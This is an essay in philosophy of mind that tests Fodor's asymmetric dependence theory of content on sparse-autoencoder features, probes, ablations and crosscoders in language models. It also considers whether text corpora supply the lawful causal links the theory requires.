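# Testing Fodor's Asymmetric Dependence Theory of Content on Features of Trained Networks

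## Fodor's theory and what a test of it must show

The asymmetric dependence theory is an account of how a symbol in the mind comes to be about something outside it. The American philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) proposed it in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in the title essay of *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). Very roughly, a symbol means *dog* if dogs cause it to occur and everything else that causes it does so only because dogs do. Philosophers call this a causal theory of content, where "content" is what a thought or symbol means.

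Fodor was writing about minds, but his conditions mention only causes and the relations between them, so their wording also allows them to be applied to trained neural networks, such as those behind today's language models. Interpretability researchers study the internals of these networks and often report a unit "for" dogs or some other kind of thing. They usually choose the label by looking at the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. But a unit that responds to dogs and occasionally to foxes might represent dogs, in which case its responses to foxes are errors, or it might represent both dogs and foxes, in which case they are correct. The record of its responses would be the same either way. Fodor designed his theory to solve this kind of problem.

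### The crude causal theory and the disjunction problem

Fodor held that thinking is computation over internal symbols, which combine into something like sentences in a language of thought, or Mentalese. A complex symbol gets its meaning from its parts. *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins's chapter on Fodor's theory, therefore takes the remaining problem to be how a primitive symbol, one with no meaningful parts, gets its meaning. Fodor also wanted an explanation that a natural scientist could accept. In a passage quoted in Paul Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content*, he asks for "sufficient conditions for one bit of the world to be about" another bit, in terms that are neither semantic nor about anyone's beliefs and intentions. Otherwise the explanation would assume what it was meant to explain.

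Causation looks like a good starting point for a theory of meaning. *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor, 1984) compares it with the older idea that a symbol means what it resembles. Resemblance is symmetric, unlike meaning, and it doesn't pick out a particular thing, since the concept *this tiger* is about one tiger even if others look just like it. Causation does better on both counts. Effects don't in general cause their causes, and if one tiger made a set of tracks, its double did not. The simplest causal theory, which Fodor calls the crude causal theory, holds that "symbol tokenings denote their causes" and that a type of symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes its tokenings. A tokening is one occurrence of a symbol, such as a single utterance of a word.

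The crude theory, on which a symbol means whatever causes it, has trouble accounting for mistakes. Suppose a symbol S ought to mean *dog*, and dogs cause tokenings of S. One foggy evening a fox causes one too. We would naturally say that the thinker has mistaken the fox for a dog, but on the crude theory S means *dog or fox in fog*, so the thinker has made no mistake. Fodor pointed out that tokenings of S correlate better with dogs-or-foxes than with dogs alone, and correlation is all the crude theorist has to go on. Every apparent error becomes a correct use of a symbol with a broader meaning. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the broader meaning joins alternatives with "or".

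Cummins shows that the theorist cannot discount the fox on the ground that foxes set off S only unreliably. If the circumstances are described in enough detail (this fox, this fog, this distance), the fox sets off S as reliably as the theorist requires. Some errors are also systematic, and so reliable, as when a person always mistakes shrews for mice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes three sources of unwanted causes besides look-alikes. A dose of LSD or a well-placed electrode could produce a tokening of S, and so could the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?". Every dog that causes S also does so through something nearer to the thinker, such as a pattern on the retina, which counts as a cause of S at least as much as the dog does. A theory of content has to keep all of these out of the meaning of S, and according to the encyclopedia,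 no theory is yet generally accepted as having done so.

### Three solutions that Fodor rejected

Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), used learning to separate true tokenings of a symbol from false ones. While a pupil is learning S, a teacher makes sure that only dogs cause it. After the lessons end, anything else that causes S produces a false tokening. Fodor called this move "ingenious but hopeless". He could find no moment at which people finish learning to use a symbol. Even if there were one, a fox that causes S after the lessons would have caused it during them, had a fox been present. Dretske's own theory counts what would have happened as well as what did, so it implies that the lessons tied S to dogs-or-foxes. If the reply is that the teacher would have corrected the pupil over the fox, then the teacher's intentions determine what S means, and intentions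 are among the things that a causal theory is supposed to explain.

Another proposal, which goes back to Dennis Stampe (1977), lets only the causes that operate under normal conditions determine content. A tree adds one ring a year in normal weather, so its rings stand for its age even when a drought makes them misleading. Fodor objected that the causal facts alone don't show which factors are causes and which are background conditions. We can say that a voltmeter with corroded terminals misreads the voltage only because we know what a voltmeter is for, and an artefact is for something only because somebody intended it to be. The diameter of a coin in a pocket varies with the temperature of the air and with that of the owner's body, and nothing makes one of these the thing represented and the other a background condition. Even if someone defined normality without appealing to anyone's intentions,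 the proposal would be incomplete. If S means *dog* in good light, it doesn't follow that S still means *dog* in bad light, where it could just as well mean *dog or fox*.

In 1984 Fodor hoped that biology would supply the missing purposes, since natural selection gives organs functions that nobody intended. He later rejected the idea. If rabbits have neurons that fire at dogs and make them freeze, so that they live longer, selection could have favoured sensitivity to dogs or sensitivity to things that look like dogs. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so the disjunction problem returns. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander have answered that dogs explain the rabbits' success, because dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes don't. Nicholas Agar pointed out that, by this reasoning, the neurons could equally stand for predators of a certain sort. Fodor also doubted that selection works at the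 level of single neurons. This doubt seems to me too strong to dismiss for symbols like *skyscraper*, which are much too recent for evolution to have shaped.

All three proposals look for a situation in which only dogs set off the symbol, and take its meaning from that situation. By 1990 Fodor thought this strategy was mistaken because it ignores what he called the robustness of meaning. Tokens of "cow", he wrote, "get caused in all sorts of ways", and they still mean *cow*. Only some of those ways involve error. In Boghossian's example, the thought that platypuses aren't mammals leads someone to the thought that cows are. The second thought is about cows, even though no cow is present, the thought isn't a mistake, and no biological mechanism has misfired. People think about absent things all the time, so a theory of content has to allow for mixed causes rather than idealise them away.

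### The conditions of the theory

Fodor's own proposal accepts that S has a mixture of causes and looks at how their links to S depend on each other. Foxes set off S because they look like dogs and the look of a dog sets off S. If dogs could no longer set off S, neither could foxes, but dogs still could if foxes lost that power, say because the thinker learned to tell the two apart. In his 1990 version, where cats sometimes set off "cow", the law about cats "depends on it's being a law that cows cause 'cow' tokens", and the law about cows doesn't depend on the law about cats.

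Fodor changed the details more than once, as Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, observes. The core, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, comes to this. A symbol S means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause tokenings of S.
2. For every Y that is not an X, if Ys as such actually cause tokenings of S, then their doing so depends asymmetrically on Xs' causing tokenings of S.
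3. The dependence in condition 2 is synchronic: it holds between the causal links as they stand at one time, whatever their history.

In 1990 he considered a further one, the actual-history condition:

4. Some tokenings of S have in fact had Xs as their cause.

The word "law" in condition 1 is weaker than it sounds. Hilary Putnam, in his critical lecture *A Theory of Reference*, explains that Fodor has in mind the laws of sciences such as geology, which hold other things being equal. Putnam adds that even this is too strong here, since most cats prompt nobody to say "cat", so the law can only be that cats often or sometimes do. Unlike an accidental connection, a law covers cases beyond those that occurred. For example, an apple might once have reminded somebody of dogs, but no law connects apples with the symbol for dogs.

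Condition 2 is the most important. The phrase "as such" excludes causes that matter only by coincidence. A brown dog sets off S because it is a dog, so there is no separate link from brown things to S that needs explaining. Philosophers often state the asymmetry in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone, some closer to the actual world than others. In the version Boghossian quotes from Fodor, there must be a world in which cows set off the symbol and nothing else does, and this world must be closer to ours than any in which some non-cows set it off and cows don't. Fodor's critics have pressed him hard on how to measure closeness and on what exactly has to change for a link to fail.

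Fodor distrusted this translation. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, quotes him as holding that lawful relations between properties are more basic than facts about what would happen if things were different, and that a person can know that a law holds "but not have much idea which counterfactuals are true" because of that law. An experimenter who alters a system learns what happens under that alteration. The result is evidence about how the laws depend on one another, but Fodor wouldn't have thought the dependence consists in such results.

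On Cummins's reading, condition 2 rules out the meaning *dog or fox* because a symbol that really has an "or" meaning is one whose links don't depend on each other. In S, the fox link depends on the dog link. This is the cleanest version of the answer, but not the only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* warns that Fodor gave one account in 1987 and another in 1990, and that both differ from the one in the encyclopedia's main text.

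The synchronic condition excludes dependence that lies only in the history of learning. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food, but salivation doesn't mean *food*. Similarly, suppose that someone learned to apply S to dogs by looking only at foxes. The dog link grew out of the fox link, but S still needn't mean *fox*. Its meaning depends on which link, if broken now, would break the other.

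The actual-history condition says that a symbol can mean only what has actually caused some of its tokenings. This rules out things that a thinker has never met, such as XYZ, the stock example of an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H2O. Someone who had only ever met water would also call XYZ "water", and neither the link from water to the symbol nor the link from XYZ seems to depend asymmetrically on the other. Without the condition, the symbol might therefore mean *H2O or XYZ*, a result that Dretske accepted for a thinker whose planet contains both liquids but who has met only one.

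Fodor's later theory offers these conditions only as jointly sufficient for meaning, whereas in 1984 he had asked for a condition that was both necessary and sufficient. A symbol that fails the conditions might still mean *dog* for some other reason. The theory also covers only primitive symbols. Putnam imagines a society in which "superbillionaire" is defined as a person worth at least a hundred billion dollars, and the few people who qualify keep their wealth secret. No superbillionaire ever causes anyone to use the word, yet it refers to them by definition. Putnam thinks Fodor's most plausible reply is that the theory was never meant for words with definitions.

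Finally, the conditions don't specify the mechanism that connects a symbol with what it means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, Fodor allowed that knowing what dogs look like, or that they bark, helps to connect a person's symbol with dogs, but he denied that this knowledge is part of what the symbol means. What matters, in his words, is "that your mental structures contrive to resonate to doghood", and how they manage it is a question of engineering. Because the theory leaves the mechanism open, it is reasonable to try it on a language model, which is built very differently from a brain.

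### Features of a trained network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training consists of repeatedly running the network on examples and adjusting the weights slightly so that its output comes closer to the right one. For a language model, the examples are text and the right output is the next piece of text. Engineers call these pieces tokens, a usage unrelated to tokenings of a symbol. The network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the activations of the layer before.

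A feature is something in those activations that responds to a particular kind of input. Occasionally a single number in the list, one unit, will serve. More often researchers look for a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of the numbers. To find such directions they often train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of activations *x* and rebuilds it approximately as a sum:

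*x* ≈ *c* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ(*x*)*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a direction, each *f*(*x*) is a non-negative number giving the strength of that direction in the input, and *c* is a constant. There are usually many more directions than numbers in the original list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the *f*(*x*) are zero for any one input. The features with nonzero *f*(*x*) are the active ones. A feature fires on an input when its *f*(*x*) passes a threshold the researcher chooses, and each firing stands in for a tokening.

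Researchers also change networks to see what their parts do. The most common method is ablation, in which they remove a component, or set its activation to zero or to its average value, and compare the network's behaviour before and after. Ablating a feature shows the effects of its firing, but Fodor's conditions concern the causes, so the relevant components are those between the input and the feature.

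Suppose a language model contains a feature that fires on passages about dogs, on some passages about foxes, and on the phrase "hot dog". In a sample of 1,000 firings, 800 come from passages about dogs, 150 from passages about foxes and 50 from "hot dog". An interpretability researcher would probably label it the dog feature. But *dog* covers only 80 per cent of the firings, *dog or fox* covers 95 per cent, and *dog or fox or hot dog* covers them all. If the feature's content were whatever best matched its firings, that content would always be the full list of causes, and a bigger sample wouldn't change that.

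Some solutions that Fodor rejected look more promising for a network than for a person. He objected that learning has no clear end, but a network's training ends when the engineers stop changing its weights. His other objection still applies. A fox passage that fires the feature after training may well have fired it during training too, and no teacher marked that firing wrong, because training scores the model's predictions of text and not the firings of its features. Appealing to the feature's function helps little more. One could say that its function is whatever helped the model to predict, but a feature for dogs and a feature for dogs-and-foxes might help equally, which is the same problem as with the rabbits.

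Asymmetric dependence offers a different way to decide, which is to break the dog link and the fox link separately and see whether the other survives. If the fox firings stop when the dog link fails, but the dog firings continue when the fox link fails, this is the pattern Fodor requires for *dog*. If each link survives the loss of the other, the feature looks like a case of *dog or fox*. If each fails with the other, the dependence is symmetric and condition 2 isn't met for either animal. If the dog firings depend on the fox link and not the reverse, the label was wrong and *fox* is the better candidate. To decide between *dog* and *dog or fox*, a test has to break the dog link, because the dog firings should survive the loss of the fox link on both hypotheses.

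The "hot dog" firings need the same treatment, and the result could be different. The phrase may fire the feature because it contains the word "dog", which fires the feature because it usually appears in talk of dogs. Or the feature may respond to little besides the word, in which case passages about dogs fire it only because they tend to contain the word.

A feature that fired only on dogs would make a poor test subject. Condition 2 would hold trivially, because there would be no other causes whose dependence to examine. An experiment needs features with the robustness that caused difficulty for the earlier theories.

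### The steps of a test

Fodor's conditions don't come with a laboratory procedure. The following design is a proposal put together from them.

1. **Choose the symbol.** Pick one feature, and the threshold above which it counts as firing, before any intervention. A threshold that the tester adjusts afterwards could make the fox firings appear or disappear at will.
2. **Find the causes and check that the links are lawful.** List the kinds of passage that fire the feature, then try fresh passages of each kind, including kinds of sentence that the first sample lacked. A link that holds only for the passages in which the tester noticed it gives no support to condition 1.
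3. **Say what counts as breaking a link.** The definition has to use causal terms alone. A tester who says that the dog link is broken when the feature "no longer means *dog*" has assumed the answer.
4. **Intervene in both directions.** Break the dog link and record whether fox passages and "hot dog" still fire the feature. Then go back to the unaltered network, break each of the other links in turn, and record what happens to the dog firings. The tester can do this by ablation in a finished network, or by counterfactual training, in which a second model learns from deliberately altered text.
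5. **Judge the result.** Compare the pattern with the one that condition 2 requires, and decide how much a match or a mismatch says about the feature's meaning, given that the conditions are only sufficient and that some critics think the dependencies exist only because the symbol already has a meaning.

Interpretability researchers already use several of these operations for other purposes, but it is less clear that features are the right thing to apply them to. Fodor's symbols are parts of sentences in a language of thought. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such sentences let us think indefinitely many new thoughts and rearrange the parts of one thought into another, as when we go from *the book is to the left of the cup* to *the cup is to the left of the book*. They argued that connectionist models, the forerunners of today's networks, could not explain these abilities. Fodor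 might well have denied that a direction in a network's activations is a symbol.

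## Choosing what counts as a symbol inside a network

Fodor states his conditions in terms of a symbol S and assumes that we can tell when S occurs. Nobody can yet point to a Mentalese symbol in a brain. We can inspect every activation in a neural network, but too many things there could serve as S.

We have to be able to identify a symbol without mentioning its meaning. Rupert (1998), in *On the relationship between naturalistic semantics and individuation criteria*, pointed out that a philosopher who wants to explain meaning by causes would beg the question by describing a symbol as "the representation with such and such content". So we can't identify a symbol as "the dog feature", but we can identify it as "feature 4,127 of this autoencoder, trained on layer 12". The symbol also has to recur, because laws concern types of event. Its occurrences should also affect later processing, which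 rules out things like footprints, which dogs reliably cause but which play no part in anyone's thinking.

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, collects passages from papers that use "feature" both for something inside a network and for a property of the input, such as fur. Philosophers call the thing inside the network the vehicle and what it represents the content. Here, "feature" always means the vehicle.

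*On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations* (Aydede, 2000) considers three ways to decide whether two tokens belong to the same type of vehicle. They could have the same meaning, be physically alike, or have the same functional role, which is roughly the same pattern of causal relations to stimuli, other symbols and behaviour. A test of a theory of meaning can't use sameness of meaning. Aydede sets physical likeness aside for people because two believers are very unlikely to have matching neurons, but it works well within one network, where the same weights compute the same quantity from the same layer every time.

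### Neurons, probes, autoencoder features and words

A single neuron is the easiest vehicle to identify because it has a fixed position and later layers take its value as input. But many neurons respond to unrelated things. The essay on representation quotes a description by Olah and colleagues (2020) of one that responds to the eyes and whiskers of cats, to furry legs and to the fronts of cars. If the neuron's links to these things don't depend on each other, Fodor's theory suggests that its meaning joins them with "or". However, networks seem to store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which is called superposition. In that case the neuron is a shared part of several vehicles and, like a letter in a word, has no meaning of its own.

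Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, compared neurons with directions in an image classifier. They showed 560 people images that strongly activated a neuron or a direction, and asked which of two further images belonged with them. People did better with directions. The researchers also set each activation to zero, and the classifier's score for the image fell further for directions than for neurons. The second experiment matters more for testing Fodor's theory, because his conditions don't require symbols to be easy to interpret.

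One way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates labelled examples by their activations. The probe's weights specify the direction without reference to dogs, but to get them a researcher had to sort passages into *dog* and *not dog*. If the researcher labels foxes *not dog*, training adjusts the direction until foxes stop activating it. The labels then play the role of the teacher in Dretske's theory, and a test would partly measure how the researcher classified foxes. Leaving foxes out of the labelled set would reduce this problem.

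A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call decoding alone "merely correlational" and contrast it with an experiment in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to subjects. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, similarly distinguish information in a usable format, which a successful linear probe suggests, from information that a system uses.

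In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned criteria from Fodor's 1998 work on concepts into tests. They gave five vision networks synthetic images in 18 classes, each combining a layout, a shape and a style of edge. Linear probes trained on some classes recognised the same component in others, and deleting one component left the others intact. These results fit Fodor's view that concepts are reusable parts. But the networks failed the causal test, which required classification to fall to chance when a component was deleted. The deletion method removed only one direction for each component, so the method may have caused the failure.

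A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Each of its features has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature fires, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the reconstruction of the network's activations. The causes of a firing therefore act through one vector and its effects through another. The firing also takes place in the autoencoder, which is not part of the original network. To show that the feature is a vehicle of content in the network itself, a tester has to change the network's activations along the decoder vector and see whether its later processing changes.

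An output word looks closest to Fodor's examples, which are often tokens of "cow". Each entry in a model's vocabulary has a number and recurs constantly, and it affects what follows because the model takes its own output as input for the next step. The vocabulary may hold separate entries for "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space before it, so a tester would have to justify treating them as one symbol. A more serious problem is that "dog" is already an English word. If it refers to dogs when a model prints it, that might be because of how English speakers use it, and an experiment on the model alone could not rule that out.

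The autoencoder feature is probably the best starting point of the four, mainly because nobody has to decide in advance what it is about. But it also has problems, some of which could produce a false result.

### The threshold

A Mentalese symbol either occurs or doesn't, whereas activation comes in degrees. Consider again the invented feature with 1,000 firings, and suppose that its threshold was 1. In the same sample, other thresholds might have given these counts:

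| Threshold | Dog | Fox | "Hot dog" | Cat | Dog share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 400 | 60 | 640 | 45% |
| 1 | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 80% |
| 4 | 600 | 15 | 35 | 0 | 92% |
| 8 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The network is the same in every row, and only the activation threshold changes. At a threshold of 0.1, cats are a candidate cause of the feature. At 8, the feature has only one kind of cause, so condition 2 holds trivially.

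Fixing the threshold in advance stops a tester from picking a convenient one, but the threshold can still distort the result. Suppose an ablation cuts every activation of the feature to a quarter of its value. With the threshold still at 1, only passages whose activations used to exceed 4 now fire the feature, so 600 of the 800 dog firings survive but only 15 of the 150 fox firings. The tester records that the dog link lasted longer than the fox link. A stronger ablation silences the feature altogether, and the tester records that both links failed together. These two results match the pattern that Fodor requires for *dog*, but neither link depends on the other. The fox activations were lower to begin with. A careful tester would repeat the analysis at several thresholds and compare the proportional fall in activation for each kind of passage, since an equal fall for all of them shows only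 that the feature got weaker.

Some autoencoders come with a threshold, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, training sets a separate threshold for each feature, but it does so to reconstruct accurately from few features, which is no reason to think that the threshold marks when a symbol occurs. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the strongest activations on each input, for example the top 64, so whether a fox passage fires the dog feature depends on how strongly the other features respond. An intervention could silence the dog feature merely by strengthening another feature, so a tester would do better to avoid this design or to use the activations before the cut.

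### Feature absorption

A feature can also fail to fire on inputs that its label covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied how the language model Gemma-2-2B represents the first letters of words. One autoencoder feature, number 6510, seemed to stand for "starts with S". It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" correctly. Another feature, number 1085, fired on variants of that word. When the researchers ablated the features active on "short" one at a time, ablating 1085 reduced the model's ability to name the first letter by far the most. The decoder vector of 1085 contained a component along the "starts with S" direction that a probe had found, and once they removed that component, ablating 1085 had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption, in which a narrower feature replaces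 a broader one on some inputs.

The penalty on using many features at once causes this. Every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word beginning with S, so a full description would need two features. The autoencoder can use just one by adding the S direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off, and the reconstruction is just as good. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial case with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one occurred only alongside another, the more general feature stopped firing wherever the specific one was present.

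They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. More training data doesn't reliably help either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million activations with ones trained on 500 million, and those trained on less data often showed less absorption.

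Suppose a greyhound feature has absorbed part of the dog feature, so that the dog feature now fires on every breed except greyhounds. Condition 1 still holds for *dog*, because it requires only that dogs often cause firings. But *dog other than a greyhound* also meets all the conditions. Such dogs cause firings, the link from foxes to firings depends on the link from these dogs, and greyhounds cause no firings that need explaining. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer *dog*. The feature's failure to fire on greyhounds comes from the autoencoder's penalty, and the network itself may treat greyhounds just like other dogs.

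A tester can look for these gaps by training a probe and listing the passages where the probe responds but the feature doesn't. If a narrower feature has the effect in those passages, the two features could count together as one symbol. But the choice of S would then again depend on the tester's idea of a dog, because the probe's labels reflect that idea.

### Different features on different runs

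Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, and the features it learns depend heavily on them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small model, Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. Only 42 per cent of the features had a close counterpart in the other run, and only 30 per cent did for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. Even among nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others, and some of these had clear interpretations. They concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

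The earlier *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to changes in random seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute such differences to smaller autoencoders and an older design, which they also found more stable than TopK.

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee repeatable features. Ghosh and colleagues found that the smaller runs reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million run, but in one setting only 2 per cent of the features in a 5-million run strictly matched features in the 500-million run. For a 50-million run, 29 per cent matched.

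Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature from one run reappeared in the others. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction and mattered far more to the model's predictions. The unstable ones tended to respond to rare fragments of words or punctuation, but as a group they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. This suggests that the runs captured the same real structure using different directions.

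Features that don't reappear across runs may still be useful for testing Fodor's theory, though excluding them is an obvious precaution. Any direction in a layer has a value on every input, whether or not an autoencoder found it, and its causal links to dogs and foxes are real. However, there are infinitely many directions, and a theory that assigned content to all of them would be uninformative. Reappearance across runs is some reason to single one out, and a large effect on later processing is a better one.

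### The same symbol after an intervention

To say that the fox link would fail if the dog link did, we have to compare S with and without the dog link, so we need to know that it is still S. In a finished network with an unaltered autoencoder, we can identify S by physical likeness, because the same encoder vector reads the same layer before and after an ablation. The only worry is that a drastic ablation may produce activations unlike any in the autoencoder's training data, making its feature values unreliable.

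Once somebody trains a new autoencoder, the features come in a new order and have to be matched. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues paired each feature with its nearest neighbour using only decoder vectors, and allowed several features to share a neighbour. The two pairing rules gave almost identical sets of matched features in their data, so the choice between them matters little.

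The cut-off matters more, because the Hungarian algorithm gives every feature a partner, even when the match is poor. Ghosh and colleagues prove that even when encoder and decoder vectors agree on the partner, the similarity can be low. They also prove that two autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if several conditions hold. The most demanding condition is that every best solution to the training problem contains the same features, apart from their order. This condition fails if a region of the activation space has several equally good sets of directions, as the GPT-2 results suggest.

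All these comparisons concern one network. Retraining the network itself, as in counterfactual training, is harder, since the tenth neuron of one network has no special relation to the tenth neuron of another and the cosine between their directions tells us nothing. A common tool for this case is the crosscoder, an autoencoder that takes in the activations of two models together. Each of its features has one firing strength but a separate decoder vector for each model. If the vector for one model shrinks to nothing, researchers usually conclude that the feature exists only in the other. For a base model and the chat model made from it, they often use the measure

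Δ = ½ [1 + (‖*d*_chat‖ − ‖*d*_base‖) / max(‖*d*_chat‖, ‖*d*_base‖)]

which is near 0 for a feature found only in the base model, near ½ for a shared one and near 1 for one found only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the measure can mislead. The sparsity penalty in the original crosscoder design can force a feature's base vector to zero even though the base model has the feature. The crosscoder can also describe the same thing in the base model with a different combination of features. They tested how well each supposedly new feature could reconstruct the base model's activations, and found that the base model had many of the "chat-only" features. A crosscoder with a different sparsity rule largely avoided the problem.

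Crosscoders can also make the opposite error and treat different features as shared. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that standard crosscoders favour shared features because training rewards a feature for helping to reconstruct both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports many "shared" features whose two decoder vectors were almost perpendicular. In a test of Fodor's theory, mistaking a surviving symbol for a new one would look like the loss of S, while mistaking a different symbol for a shared one would look like its survival. A crosscoder feature also has a single firing strength for both models, so it can't register that a fox passage fires S in one model and not in the other, which is what the tester wants to know.

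Matching features across networks by their effects is better than matching them by what fires them. Matching by what fires them uses no semantic terms, but it relies on the links under test. If retraining has broken the dog link, the best match will be some other feature that still responds to dogs, hiding the break. To match by effects, the tester would look for the feature whose ablation changes the new model's predictions in the same way, then check what fires it. This types symbols by part of their functional role, and Aydede argues that functional roles are hard for two thinkers to share, since the role of one symbol depends on the others around it. Fodor, in a passage that Aydede quotes, denied that vehicles are individuated "with respect to their causal roles" at all. He relied on syntax and meaning instead, and a feature has no obvious syntax.

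When training continues from an existing network, there is also continuity between stages, which gives us good reason to treat a feature that changes gradually as the same feature. Two networks trained separately from scratch have no such continuity between them. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to follow features from one stage of training to the next, but cautions that crosscoder features only approximate what the network has learned.

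### Are features symbols in Fodor's sense?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's shared doubt concerned structure. In one of their examples, which Lovering and Pavlick discuss, someone reasons that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference works only if "rabbits" is the same symbol in both premises. An autoencoder feature could meet this requirement, since one feature can fire in many contexts. It is harder to meet the requirement that symbols combine into ordered structures. An autoencoder describes an activation as a sum, which has no order, so adding the features for *John*, *loves* and *Mary* gives the same result as adding those for *Mary*, *loves* and *John*. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that their tests don't address this problem, since their composite concepts are plain conjunctions.

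A defender of features can reply that a language model keeps a separate list of activations for each piece of text, so order may depend on which feature fires at which position. Millière and Buckner review evidence that language models are sensitive to sentence structure, even when many words separate a verb from its subject. Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a network "can perfectly well implement" a system of symbols. Whether today's models do so is an empirical question, and researchers can look for the answer across positions as well as in the sum of features at one position.

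Symbols in Fodor's theory are also part of attitudes such as belief and desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes believing something as standing in a particular psychological relation to a mental sentence, with a different relation for each other attitude. The firing of the dog feature isn't enough for a network to believe, want or wonder anything about dogs, and nobody has shown which further facts about the network would be enough.

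The asymmetric dependence conditions don't require sentences or propositional attitudes. If a feature met the conditions and Fodor's followers still denied that it meant anything, they would have to add a condition that the feature must already be a symbol, and then say in non-semantic terms what a symbol is.

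## Whether text supplies the lawful links the theory needs

Fodor's first condition requires a law that dogs cause tokenings of S. Such a law is easy to imagine for people, because they see dogs. Many current models process images as well as text, but in a model trained on text alone, dogs can activate a feature only through what people write about them. It isn't obvious that such an indirect connection could be a law.

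### From a dog to a firing

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes the route from the world to a network's activations as a series of influences. Things in the world shape what people do, which shapes how they talk and write. Their writing becomes training data, training on that data sets the weights, and the weights determine the activations that a new input produces.

This description confuses how the model acquired its feature with how a particular dog can set the feature off today. Suppose a dog knocks over a bin, its owner writes to a friend about it, the friend pastes the message into a chatbot, and the feature fires. Condition 1 is about connections like this one. How the feature came to exist matters much less, because Fodor's dependence is synchronic. People's symbols have accidental histories too. A child may learn what dogs are from one bad-tempered terrier, but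 Fodor asks whether dogs the child has never met would set off the symbol, not whether there is a law that children meet terriers.

A corpus, the body of text on which engineers train a model, is only one accidental sample of human writing. This is a problem for condition 1 only if some accident of the sample has become part of the link. Going through Tuesday's route step by step helps to check whether that has happened.

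The link from dogs to what people write is weak but probably lawful. Most dogs never prompt anyone to write anything, but, as with Putnam's cats, the law need only be that they sometimes do. Such a law covers dogs not yet born and towns from which nobody has collected text.

The step from the writer to the passage can lose information. The owner may write only "he's done it again", which the friend understands and a stranger doesn't. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, measure this loss. They write M for what a speaker means, U for the words and C for the context that speaker and listener share. For someone who has only the words, the remaining uncertainty about M is

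H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

Here H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that even a listener with the full context would have, and I(M; C | U) is the part that the context would remove. From this they derive an upper limit on *p*, the probability of recovering the speaker's meaning from the words alone:

*p* ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(*p*)] / log(|M| − 1)

In this formula |M| is the number of possible meanings and H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*. If there are nine possible meanings and the words leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty, *p* can't exceed about 76 per cent, however good the model is and however much text it was trained on. Cheng and Cotterell study what speakers intend, which isn't the same as what their words refer to. They also count earlier conversation as part of the context, and a language model may well have that. In any case, a limit like this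 doesn't threaten condition 1, because a link that holds three times in four can still be a law with exceptions.

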